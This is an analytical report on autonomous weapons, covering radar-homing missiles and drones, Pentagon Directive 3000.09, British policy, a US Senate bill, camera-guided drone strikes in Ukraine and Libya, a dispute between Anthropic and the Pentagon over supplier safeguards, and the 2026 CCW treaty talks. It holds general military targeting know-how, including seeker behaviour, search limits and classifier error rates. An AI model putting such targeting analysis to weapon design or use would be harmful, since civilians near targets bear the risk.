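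The wording of the order could also affect which rule applies. "Any SA-6 radar in the valley" describes a type of target, while "the four SA-6 batteries of this regiment" describes a discrete group, much like the directive's example of a particular flotilla. The same missile with the same target list could hit the same radar under either order, so only the mission plan and the intelligence behind it would show which rule applied.

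A Harpy-type drone sent to search an area counts as autonomous, so it would need all the signatures. It would do well on some of the reviewers' points, because planners can set its search area in advance and engineers can correct a stored list of signals more easily than they can retrain an image-recognition system. It would have more difficulty meeting the requirement to stop or ask an operator when it cannot finish on time. Without a radio link it cannot ask, so it would have to end the search by itself. The reviewers would also have to decide whether operators can "deactivate" a drone that nobody can call back.

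The ethical principle about deactivation might not cover radar-hunting weapons, because it applies only to AI. A seeker that compares radar pulses with a stored list is arguably not AI, so an older, cruder weapon could be exempt from a safeguard that applies to a newer one.

The directive's flow chart exempts a weapon from review if it is "only intended to be used" as a semi-autonomous one. An American service that bought Harpys and wrote a doctrine limiting them to known radar sites could therefore argue that they needed no review. The drones would still be able to search a wide area, and only the rule against using them outside their approved role would prevent the service from using them that way. This matters in practice because Palladyne AI is now offering Harpy to the US military.

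### Legal reviews and British policy

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol of 1977 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party to the Protocol, but its own directives require a legal review of every weapon it acquires, including those exempt from senior review.

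A legal review assesses a weapon and its expected use, so it cannot settle whether a particular attack will be lawful. HARM passes easily in principle, since a crew can aim it at a specific military objective. A Harpy-type drone might be lawful over a desert front but unlawful over a city where civilian or neutral radars resemble its targets. Lawyers can approve such a weapon with conditions, which commanders must then follow. The Protocol does not require states to publish their reviews and does not assign an outside body to check them.

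Software makes it harder to say when a weapon is new. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026), an article on how to improve weapons reviews, starts from the problem that battlefield technology changes faster than armed forces do. Directive 3000.09 calls for a new senior review if an approved weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved, and it leaves that judgement to officials. Adding one more radar model to a drone's target list would probably not require a new review, but an update that let the drone attack jammers as well, as an update to HARM did for that missile, might.

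Britain has been a party to the Protocol since 1998, so Article 36 binds it directly, and its military lawyers carry out the required reviews. Its policy on autonomy has relied more on definitions and broad promises than on a list of required signatures. British doctrine from 2017 reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that could understand "higher-level intent and direction", and the government said it had no such weapons and did not intend to develop them. Harpy does not meet that definition, so Britain could have bought it without breaking that promise.

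In 2022 the Ministry of Defence adopted a more useful test. It ruled out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", but accepted that people can provide this by setting a weapon's limits in advance as well as by supervising it live. A Harpy with a small search area and a short time limit might therefore pass. In 2023 a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, and the government declined. The British phrase is about as open to interpretation as the American one, and Britain has published no equivalent of the Pentagon's list of who must sign off on a weapon and what they must verify.

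### Criticisms and the department's replies

Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive "an inadequate response" to the risks of autonomous weapons. It wanted national law and an international treaty instead, with limits on the use of waivers in the meantime. It also noted that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has been active in armed drone operations. Klare (2023), writing for the Arms Control Association, said the revision seemed designed to make it easier to bring autonomous weapons into service.

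The department did not really dispute that last point. Michael Horowitz, then at the Pentagon, had said that the "fundamental approach in the directive remains sound", and Breaking Defense (2023) reported the department's position that the directive sets requirements and does not prohibit any particular weapon. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense found no major new restrictions in the 2023 text and considered it helpful mainly because the flow chart and the working group made the process clearer. Lawfare also judged that the substance had changed little, and welcomed the clearer line between weapons that need extra scrutiny and those that do not.

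Clearer procedures help if officials had been avoiding autonomous weapons because they misread the directive as a ban, but they do little to address the concern that the exemptions are too wide.

Secrecy makes it difficult to judge how well the process works. In September 2023 the department told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review process "with regard to any particular weapon system". It said the policy exists to ensure that it can field autonomous weapons safely, responsibly and lawfully if it needs them. Some secrecy is reasonable, because an enemy could learn from a published review how to defeat a radar-hunting weapon. But the department could still publish how many weapons it has reviewed, approved, rejected or excused from review by waiver. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the senior review has ever stopped a weapon.

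*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by the GAO on Pentagon weapons and other projects that use AI. Officials said that these projects did not always adhere closely to the department's AI guidelines. They included weapons for recognising targets and for seeing through camouflage. The finding concerns the guidelines rather than the senior review, but the directive relies on the department's AI principles as one of its safeguards.

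Critics have objected most persistently to the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". American diplomats have defended its vagueness by saying that the right level depends on the setting. That is a fair reason not to require a person to approve every shot, but the department could still define the phrase separately for each kind of weapon. For a radar-hunting drone, it could specify how recent the intelligence must be or how long the drone may search.

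### A bill in Congress

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the review process into law and make the standard more specific. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the bill would require systems to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or end an attack, and have a fail-safe for manual control. Systems would also have to send their controllers adequate monitoring data and record how they selected targets.

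A Harpy without a radio link would fail several of these requirements if the bill applied them literally. So would HARM, if the bill covers semi-autonomous weapons. Congress would then have to exempt such weapons, accept limits set before launch as supervision, or require a radio link that an enemy could jam. The records would be useful in any case. After the strike on Catia La Mar, they could have shown whether the missile was following a signal and, if so, which one.

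The committee also wanted a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Such a record could have warned Patriot crews in Kuwait in 2003, whom nobody had told that a battery in Jordan had already seen false missile tracks. The bill gives much of the responsibility for testing to DOT&E, but the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

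The House committee's shorter version would require the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when updating the directive, but would leave the details to the department. None of this was law by early December. A new text dated 8 December, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), was still a bill.

CSIS wants a broader change, to the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon. Officials usually apply the directive to the missile or drone that delivers the explosive. CSIS argues that command software should also count if it can combine sensor data, choose targets and assign drones to them without an operator. This follows from the directive's wording, which defines an autonomous weapon by who selects the target, not by its physical form. But CSIS's proposal is arguably too broad, because it would include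 any software agent whose actions "can lead to a kill or to destruction". That could cover a program that only sorts radar reports for a human analyst.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The directive also became part of a dispute over whether a supplier may set its own limits. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring companies to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March the Pentagon responded with what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company.

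Directive 3000.09 does not forbid autonomous weapons, so Anthropic was refusing a use that the Pentagon's reviewers could have approved. The directive has no category called "fully autonomous", and Just Security warns that people routinely confuse the various terms. A contract that used "fully autonomous" would need to define it, for example to make clear whether it covered a supervised defence such as Patriot.

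"Any lawful use" is a looser limit than the directive, which adds reviews and tests that the law of armed conflict does not require. A company that accepted the Pentagon's terms would therefore depend for those safeguards on a policy that the Pentagon can waive or rewrite. The government responds that commanders are accountable for how they use a weapon, and that a supplier should not be able to switch off a system during a war.

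The June memorandum from the White House adopted the government's position. It requires contracts or other measures to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system on which American forces depend. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year. It also requires military AI to be "controllable", defining this as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A HARM in flight would not meet that definition, but the requirement applies only to AI.

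## From radar signals to images: AI-guided munitions in Ukraine

HARM and Harpy can attack only objects that transmit. Some newer munitions find their targets in camera images, using software trained on example pictures. In 2026 both Russia and Ukraine were testing drones that use such software to choose a target without an operator. A camera greatly increases the number of possible targets because it can show any vehicle, building or person, not just the few objects that have a radar.

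### Signals and appearances

Few civilians own anything that transmits like an air-defence radar. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare, wrote in a 2021 article that a child walking down a street does not carry a high-powered radar, but an image-recognition system might mistake the child for a soldier. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints the article as part of a teaching case for the Red Cross.

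According to Bode and Watts, Harpy and Taiwan's Chien Hsiang automatically abort the attack and go back to circling if the crew switches off the radar.

Radar signals can also be ambiguous. Airports, weather services and ships use radar, but a seeker with an accurate list of target radars will ignore most civil radars because their signals differ from those of air-defence radars. It could still attack an allied radar of a listed model or a decoy transmitter that imitates a listed signal.

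A camera-guided weapon analyses many images a second. In each image the software, usually a neural network, marks regions that may contain an object and scores each region for every class it has learned, such as "tank" or "lorry". If the score for a target class passes a threshold set by engineers, the weapon can steer towards the object. With a higher threshold, the weapon mistakes fewer harmless objects for targets but fails to recognise more real ones.

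The network learns these classes from labelled pictures, without anyone writing a rule for what a tank looks like. In an April 2026 paper, the American policy group ARI contrasts this with Patriot and Aegis, which follow if-then rules that engineers can trace after an accident. After the loss of the Tornado, investigators could recommend tighter criteria for Patriot. A neural network has no single criterion to tighten, so engineers have to retrain it and then check that it has not become worse at something else.

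A trained neural network normally gives the same output for the same image, so ARI's further claim that neural networks are not deterministic is not quite right. The difficulty is that nobody can reliably predict how a network will respond to images unlike its training pictures, and it may be confidently wrong. The Pentagon's Project Maven software, which finds objects in drone footage, had been trained on pictures from Afghanistan. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the software was of little use there until it was trained on pictures of Ukraine. Snow, dusk, smoke and camouflage can cause the same problem on a familiar battlefield. An enemy can also cause errors on purpose. Researchers have made image-recognition software misread a stop sign as a speed limit sign by sticking pieces of tape on the stop sign.

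Images contain useful information that a radar signal lacks. A camera might show that an antenna stands on a school roof. But the weapon could act on this only if engineers had trained it to recognise schools and programmed it to break off the attack when it detects one.

### One target area, two seekers

Suppose an enemy battery with one radar truck and three launcher trucks is hiding on the edge of a town. A commander can send either a Harpy-type drone or a camera-guided drone trained to recognise the battery's vehicles. The table shows what each drone might attack.

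| Object in the area | Radar-homing drone | Camera-guided drone |
|---|---|---|
| Radar truck, transmitting | Yes | Probably |
| Radar truck, switched off | No | Probably |
| Three launcher trucks | No | Probably |
| Decoy transmitter | Yes, if it imitates the signal well | No, unless it looks like a target vehicle |
| Inflatable dummy launcher | No | Probably |
| Airport radar | No, if its signal differs from the list | No |
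| Allied battery of the same model | Yes, if it is transmitting | Probably |
| 400 civilian lorries | No | Some, by mistake |

The camera-guided drone's main military advantage is that it can find the battery even if the battery stays silent, and its main disadvantage is the risk to the lorries. If it recognises 90 per cent of the enemy vehicles and mistakes 1 per cent of the lorries for enemy vehicles, it would on average pick out 3.6 enemy vehicles and 4 civilian lorries. The next table varies these assumed figures and leaves out the dummy and the allied battery.

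| Setting | Civilian lorries | Enemy vehicles recognised | Lorries mistaken for targets | Lorries as a share of everything it picks out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town, clear weather | 400 | 90% | 1% | 53% |
| Town, better software | 400 | 90% | 0.1% | 10% |
| Town, snow | 400 | 60% | 3% | 83% |
| Almost empty front line | 4 | 90% | 1% | 1% |

The top and bottom rows show different results for the same software because the share of mistakes depends on how many harmless objects there are for each target, as it did with Patriot in 2003. A hit rate from a test range, where nearly every truck is a target, is therefore a poor guide to what the drone would do in a town.

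A longer search increases the number of mistakes. If the drone looked at each lorry ten times and its errors were independent, the chance of misidentifying a given lorry at least once would rise from 1 per cent to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 per cent, which would mean 38 lorries instead of 4. The true number would probably fall between these figures, because a lorry that the software classifies correctly once will usually look much the same the next time.

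### Following a target or choosing one

The term "AI drone" covers drones with different functions. A Ukrainian news report, UNN's *Без GPS и постоянной связи* (2026), describes AI that helps drones and missiles navigate, recognise targets and correct their course under jamming. Navigating by comparing the ground with stored pictures does not involve selecting a target.

With software that follows a target, the operator chooses an object by marking it on the screen, and the software stores what that part of the image looks like. It then finds the closest match in each new image and steers the munition to keep that match in the centre of the view, even if the radio link fails. Software that chooses a target itself compares everything in view with the types of object it was trained to recognise, so it doesn't need an operator to mark one.

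Both armies had used machine vision on a large scale only to follow targets that operators had chosen, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), an account of a New York Times investigation published in August. Drones often lose their link to the operator near the target because of jamming, or because hills and buildings block the signal as the drone descends. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour that loses its link 500 metres from the target flies on without operator control for 18 seconds. In that time the operator cannot call it off if a civilian car pulls up, and the software might switch to a similar vehicle beside the target.

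Even so, the operator saw the target and its surroundings a few seconds earlier. A pilot who fires a HARM from 100 kilometres away usually has only a signal and an approximate position. A drone that follows an operator's choice does better than the older missile by Article 36's standard of adequate information about the target.

The same drone may be able to attack with or without an operator's approval. Bode and Watts found that manufacturers or others described at least eight of the 24 loitering munitions in their 2023 catalogue as having some form of target-recognition software. They concluded that the weapons they examined appeared to have a latent ability to select and attack targets by themselves. An armed force might then remove the need for approval by changing the software, with no visible change to the drone.

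### What the UN panel found in Libya

In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported on an offensive that Libya's government had begun near Tripoli a year earlier. According to the panel, drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down retreating troops and supply convoys of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The Kargu-2 is a small, four-rotor Turkish drone that dives at its target and explodes. The panel wrote that these weapons could attack without a data connection to an operator, and called this "fire, forget and find". Several news outlets then suggested that autonomous machines might have hunted people for the first time.

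The panel did not establish this. It wrote "or" between remotely piloted aircraft and Kargu-2s, so either could have carried out any particular attack. It described how the weapons were programmed but did not identify an attack in which a Kargu-2 had chosen its own target. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) notes that the panel did not say for certain that such systems had killed anyone. The panel's phrase "significant casualties" refers to Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems. Government forces were also using artillery and rockets in the same offensive.

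Experts disagreed about what the passage meant. Kallenborn thought it "heavily implies" that learning software had selected targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London, whose reading is closer to the text, accepted that the Kargu-2 could work autonomously but said nobody necessarily knew that it had.

The manufacturer, STM, had advertised learning algorithms for use against targets including vehicles and people. After the panel's report, STM's chief executive said the company's AI was "mostly used for navigation purposes", as Bode and Watts note, which does not rule out its use for targeting. Video or wreckage also might not show whether a person was flying a Kargu-2, because, as Kallenborn said, it looks the same either way.

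The Pantsir crews sometimes relied on cameras instead of radar to avoid jamming, but still suffered losses. Keeping the radar off would have protected them from a Harpy, but not from an attacker with a camera.

### The Lancet

The evidence that Russia's Lancet chooses its own targets is weaker. The Lancet is a loitering munition with a camera, and an operator normally picks the target from its video. Bode and Watts found references to AI for only two munitions in their catalogue, the Lancet-3 and the Kargu-2, but they did not list the Lancet among the munitions with target-recognition software. They also cite Gregory Allen of the think tank CSIS, who judged in May 2022 that Russia had probably not used AI-enabled weapons in Ukraine.

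This was the case in early 2023, and later versions may differ. Video of a strike would not be enough to show a difference, because a box around a vehicle on the screen could mark a target that the operator chose or one that the software found.

### Three deaths in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) quotes Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, who called the incident the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. The Insider and Meduza both rely on a New York Times investigation, so neither independently confirms it.

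The physical evidence is much better than in Libya. According to Meduza, the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. They had cameras but no antennas to contact an operator. Inside the drone, investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a civilian minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars. It was not encrypted, so they could view pictures of the terrain along the route and code that, they said, showed which kinds of object the drone had been trained to attack.

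Without an antenna, nobody could have steered the drone by radio or approved its final choice, but a drone that flies to a fixed position does not need an antenna. The main evidence that this one chose a target is Ukrainian experts' description of the code. Nvidia confirmed only that the photographs showed its module. Reporters examined two similar drones, but the article does not show wreckage from the one that killed the three civilians. Ukraine is a party to the war, though its account is detailed and its experts had found similar wreckage before 6 July.

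Headlines such as *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) leave out what people decided. According to both accounts of the investigation, an operator chose the petrol station, and the drone was to find something there that it recognised, such as a propane tank. The drone would be autonomous under the Red Cross's test, but it might be semi-autonomous under the American directive, because the tanks at one petrol station might count as a "specific target group".

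The Insider reports that the drone never reached the propane tanks because it failed to get round a nearby building and exploded there. The known failure was therefore in steering rather than in recognising the target. People had also sent it to a petrol station in a city, where even a drone that worked perfectly would have exploded beside the tanks. The case shows that a weapon can kill civilians after its operators have given up the final choice, but neither account of the investigation gives a hit rate, so we can't tell how often the software picks the wrong object.

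According to Ukraine, Russia had been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said in July that Ukraine was testing its own in Russian-occupied Crimea. Meduza knew of no reported deaths from the Ukrainian tests.

### Drones over Kyiv

In early December 2026, Russia attacked Kyiv in daylight with jet-powered drones. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that those that struck on 2 December had autonomous guidance. She adds that some Russian designs can find, select and strike a target without an operator, but does not say that these drones did so. The systems can run on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small hobby computer, or on a Chinese equivalent that costs about $100. With hardware this cheap, Aviram may be right that the radio link will become optional.

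Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to the Ukrainian president, said that the standard program keeps a jammed drone searching for a target as long as it has fuel, while a different program makes it strike anywhere (Skuratov, 2026, *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей*, a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report). He also said that jamming can neither bring the drones down nor redirect them, and that the missiles that work against them are all imported (Stanovych, 2026, *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv*).

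A drone that keeps searching resembles a Harpy, but a Harpy attacks only if it receives a matching radar signal. Software that accepts buildings or vehicles as targets will almost always find one over a city. A drone that strikes wherever it happens to be doesn't select a target. Anyone who programs a drone to do this over a city accepts in advance that it may hit any building, which is very hard to reconcile with the duty to attack only military objectives.

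On 3 December a jet-powered drone hit a shopping centre in the Obolon district and killed at least four people. Another hit a block of flats and killed one person. Skuratov does not say whether software chose either building or whether jamming affected the drones, so these deaths cannot be counted as cases of autonomous target selection.

The Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin, whom Kryzhanivska cites, estimated that Russia launched 60 to 65 such drones at Kyiv in daylight within 48 hours. He argues that Russia was testing the drones on the city, adjusting their camera guidance and judging the results from residents' videos. Daylight attacks would suit that purpose, but they also frighten people, and Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute attributes the strikes on central Kyiv to a change of tactics and a greater willingness to take risks.

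Russia has also tried to keep its operators in contact with long-range drones. In October, *Very difficult to defeat* (Moroziuk, 2026) described drones with cameras and mesh networks, in which each drone can relay signals for the others. An operator can then see the city and steer the drone to a particular building. A military can therefore respond to jamming without removing the operator. But keeping an operator does not protect civilians if the operator is aiming at them or does not care about the risk to them.

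None of these 2026 reports describes a drone in Ukraine that searches for radars by itself. The best-documented radar-homing weapon there is still HARM.

### Which safeguards still work

Commanders can still limit the area and time of a search. To stay within an area, however, a drone must know its position, and one that navigates by comparing the ground with stored pictures may get lost after snowfall or heavy bombardment. A time limit is simpler to enforce. Engineers could program a drone to disarm itself or crash in an empty area when its time runs out or it gets lost. The makers of the program that Beskrestnov describes chose instead to have it continue the search until the fuel is gone.

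Exclusion zones for image-guided munitions have to cover much more than those for radar-hunting weapons. For a drone that recognises lorries, planners would have to exclude every road and car park with civilian traffic, which would leave the drone almost nowhere to search in a town.

A list of permitted target types offers less protection when a weapon recognises targets from images than when it detects radar signals. People can write down a radar's frequency and pulse spacing and check them against recordings. But a neural network applies the label "military lorry" based on whatever it has learned from its training pictures, which may include the mud or forest around the lorries. In 2021 the Red Cross proposed limiting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature and banning those that target people, but the first limit depends on the software recognising objects correctly.

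A radar crew can switch off its radar, but people have no comparable way to avoid a munition that identifies targets from images. The driver of a civilian lorry cannot change how the lorry looks and will not know which features the software associates with a target. The automatic abort that follows the loss of a radar signal also has only a weak equivalent, in that a camera may lose sight of an object behind smoke or a building.

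A person can approve a drone's attack only while the drone has a communications link to them. ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for urgent defences. It argues that people need about three seconds to form a basic picture of the situation and gain little after seven. An operator who marks a target before the drone locks on could often meet this rule, but a drone without an antenna could not, because it cannot receive the operator's decision. Time alone is also not enough to prevent mistakes, since the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide.

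Bode and Watts recommend banning all machine learning from the targeting functions of loitering munitions. This would prevent the errors in the worked example. Depending on how states defined "targeting functions", it could also ban software that only follows a target a person has chosen. Without that software, a drone would be less likely to hit the target its operator chose when jamming cuts the link. A ban only on learned target selection would avoid this problem, but inspectors would find it harder to enforce because the same computer and camera can both select and follow targets.

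Testing has become easier in one respect, because engineers can test an image classifier on thousands of recorded pictures without firing anything, whereas the US Navy fired only eight missiles to test its AARGM upgrade. If a classifier makes no mistakes on about 3,000 independent pictures of civilian lorries, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate on such pictures is below 0.1 per cent. That figure holds only for similar pictures, so a classifier that passed in summer would need testing again in winter and after the enemy changed its camouflage.

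Investigators may also learn more from the wreckage of these drones than from that of a HARM. Reporters in Kramatorsk could identify the missile that hit the flats but not its intended target. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators learned about the route and the types of target from the drones' unencrypted computers. Russia could prevent this in future by encrypting the computers.

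## Limits on target types in the treaty talks

A limit on target types is harder to apply to the camera-guided drones over Kyiv than to a Harpy, whose targets emit signals that people can list and check. The Red Cross has pressed for such a limit since 2021. In November 2026 the parties to the CCW gave themselves two years to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons but did not decide whether it would be legally binding.

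### The Red Cross proposal

In May 2021 the ICRC asked states to ban two kinds of autonomous weapon. One ban would cover weapons whose effects the users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The other would cover weapons that target people. For all other autonomous weapons, it proposed a combination of limits on:

- the types of target, for example by allowing only objects that are military by nature
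- the duration, area and scale of use
- the setting, for example by allowing only places without civilians
- the way people and machine work together, so that somebody supervises the weapon and can switch it off in time

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) explains the first limit with the example of a civilian bus. The bus is a lawful target while soldiers are using it, but it may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes. The ICRC argues that a weapon restricted to objects such as military radars is much less likely to hit something that the law protects at that moment.

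The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons that target people would not carry a significant risk of unlawful killing, since a soldier may be wounded or trying to surrender. It also warns that police forces might use them and that armed groups might acquire or misuse them. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots objects on moral grounds that no machine can recognise a human being as a human being, so people must make any decision to end a life.

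The limit on target types does not protect people near a lawful target. A radar on a hospital roof is still military by nature, so the ICRC also wants limits on the settings where these weapons can be used.

### What the expert group agreed

The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) spent three years working on "elements of an instrument". Its mandate left open whether that instrument would be a treaty. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The successive drafts show what happened to the Red Cross limits.

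The GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 contained most of them in some form. It prohibited using autonomous weapons if their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of armed conflict requires. It did not ban targeting people. Under the draft, states "should" ensure human judgement and control by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself. They should also keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against "military objects".

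That last phrase is vaguer than the ICRC's "military objectives by nature", and might cover an ordinary office building that an army has rented. The ICRC nevertheless regarded the clause as a version of its own limit, and objected when the July 2026 draft left it out. The ICRC proposed restoring the limit in its own wording and adding a ban on weapons that target people. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, mentioned neither addition when he went through his main changes to the draft on 3 September.

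The more general limits probably survived. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of that meeting, In den Bosch said that part of the paragraph on control measures was essentially the language of the group's 2023 report. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* records that states had already agreed in 2023 that they should limit target types, duration and scope. If the general limits did survive, the limit on targets is roughly the same after three years of talks. States should restrict target types, but each state chooses which ones.

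The group made more progress on the definition. In den Bosch stated his understanding of it on 4 September, according to another United Nations transcript. A weapon counts if it can identify, select and engage targets without an operator's intervention, whatever purpose its designers intended. The group had considered definitions based on purpose or primary function but had not adopted them. The definition covers a weapon if people specify only a class of targets and the weapon picks the objects within that class. He distinguished this from a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation, that the people planning the attack have identified themselves. Nigeria's delegation had supported adding the word "specific" for clarity.

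### Three weapons, one list of limits

Harpy clearly meets this definition, because its crew specifies a class of radars and the drone finds one. Phalanx meets it in automatic mode. HARM is harder to classify, because a crew can fire it at one located radar or at any radar of a certain type that may start transmitting. If capability decides the matter, as In den Bosch said, the definition covers HARM however a crew uses it. The American directive gives more weight to intended use, so the United States could accept the group's text and still deny that it applies to most HARM shots.

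The table applies the limits to all three weapons. Unless marked otherwise, the limits are those of the Red Cross proposal.

| Limit | Harpy, searching an area | HARM, fired at one located radar | Phalanx, in automatic mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable effects | Doubtful, since they depend on which radars transmit | Pass, while the radar keeps transmitting | Mostly pass, but stray rounds have hit other ships |
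| No targeting of people | Pass | Pass | Pass, though an aircraft that meets its criteria may have a crew |
| Only objects military by nature | Pass, if the list contains only military radars | Pass, on the same condition | Pass for missiles, but it checks speed and path, not identity |
| Duration | Doubtful, at up to nine hours | Pass, at a few minutes | Doubtful, since the mode can stay on long after one attack |
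| Area | Pass, if planners set a small one | Pass for versions with impact zones, doubtful for older ones | Pass, because of the gun's short range |
| Number of attacks (December draft) | Pass, one per drone | Pass, one per missile | Fail, unless the crew sets a maximum |
| No civilians present | Depends on the area | Depends on the site | Usually pass on the open sea, doubtful in a busy strait |
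| Supervision and deactivation | Fail, without a radio link | Fail | Pass |
| Deactivation or self-destruction (December draft) | Pass, if it destroys or disarms itself when its time runs out | Doubtful | Pass |

The two radar-hunting weapons fit the limit on target type best, but there are exceptions. The Red Cross limit would rule out some lawful targets, such as an airport radar that also feeds data to an air-defence network. Its use can make it a lawful target, but it is not military by nature. Many warships also carry the same navigation radars as merchant ships. A warship is military by nature, but a seeker set to home on that radar could not tell it from a merchant ship.

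Whether a weapon meets a limit on duration depends on how long the limit is, and neither the ICRC's proposal nor the December draft gives a figure. One way to set it is to decide how much the situation may change after the crew last checks the area. If a friendly battery can drive at 20 kilometres an hour and planners want it to move no more than 5 kilometres in that time, the limit would be 15 minutes. HARM would meet that limit, since even its longest flight takes about seven and a half minutes. The British ALARM missile would exceed it, because it could hang from its parachute for perhaps 22 minutes. A Harpy would cover only 46 kilometres in 15 minutes, which would leave little or no time to wait for a radar. Counting the 15 minutes from the drone's arrival in its search area would give it time to wait, but after a flight of 100 kilometres the crew's information would already be more than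 half an hour old.

On supervision, the Red Cross proposal requires that a person be able to step in, which rules out any weapon that nobody can contact. The December draft calls for states to be able to deactivate the weapon in good time "and/or" for the weapon to have a mechanism to destroy or disable itself. A Harpy with a timer but no radio link could meet the second condition, even though its crew could not call it off after learning that a friendly unit had entered the area. HARM might fail even that condition, because a missile that lost its signal over Yugoslavia in 1999 flew on and wrecked a house near Sofia.

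The draft says only what states "should" do, so a state that ignored these limits would not be breaking a treaty. The campaign group Article 36 (2025) still considers limits on target types, duration, area and scale a core part of any effective rule. A commander could order forces to follow these limits before a treaty exists.

### The November decision

The experts' report left the next step to the CCW's review conference in Geneva in November. The 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

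*AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold 2026) describes the options before the conference. Seven countries wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol (a binding addition to the convention) by the end of 2027. Stop Killer Robots also called for a one-year deadline. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee responsible for the subject, proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol at the end.

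On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call on the CCW to begin negotiating "an instrument". The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. More states voted for this than support a treaty, perhaps because an "instrument" need not be binding. The Stop Killer Robots coalition counted 98 states for a treaty in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, published halfway through the review conference. According to the legal news service Jurist, that count included states that were merely open to negotiating one.

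The conference ended after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. According to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The News International, Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, and delegates argued for hours over a handful of words. They gave the expert group a mandate to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, which kept Schialer's two-year timetable but dropped the commitment to a protocol. States will decide only after the drafting whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

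### Who wants a treaty, and who does not

Russia says the existing law of armed conflict applies fully to weapons that use AI. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting in September, Russia's delegate said he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. He called human control important but wanted each state to decide its form. Under such a rule, Russia could describe programming a drone's route and target types before launch as human control, even if the drone had no antenna to receive radio commands in flight.

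According to Al-Monitor (2026), the United States also argues that existing law is enough and prefers voluntary norms. It seems to object more to the legal form than to the content. On 3 September the American delegate said the draft dealt well with the need for both prohibitions and regulation and was a good basis for further work. He mainly wanted it to state the law accurately, since countries are party to different treaties.

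Israel has long taken a similar view and has stressed that more precise weapons could spare civilians. It also has a commercial interest, because the state-owned IAI makes Harpy. India voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. It considered a binding treaty premature and wanted the subject to stay in the CCW, where it has a veto. India was not among the five states that voted against the October 2026 resolution.

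China told the September meeting that it supports the "continuous development of rules" within the convention and wants a mandate acceptable to all parties. In a 2018 paper it had favoured banning a very narrow category of weapon, one that nobody can stop once it has started, that kills indiscriminately and keeps learning by itself. That ban would not cover Harpy, which cannot learn, so China could support it and keep its Harpys and its own ASN-301.

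The group of seven is Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Austria argues that without common rules each state will interpret the law in its own way. The Pentagon's and the ICRC's definitions support this, since they can put the same HARM shot in different categories. The law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, as Russia says, but it does not specify how long a Harpy may search before its crew can no longer foresee the result.

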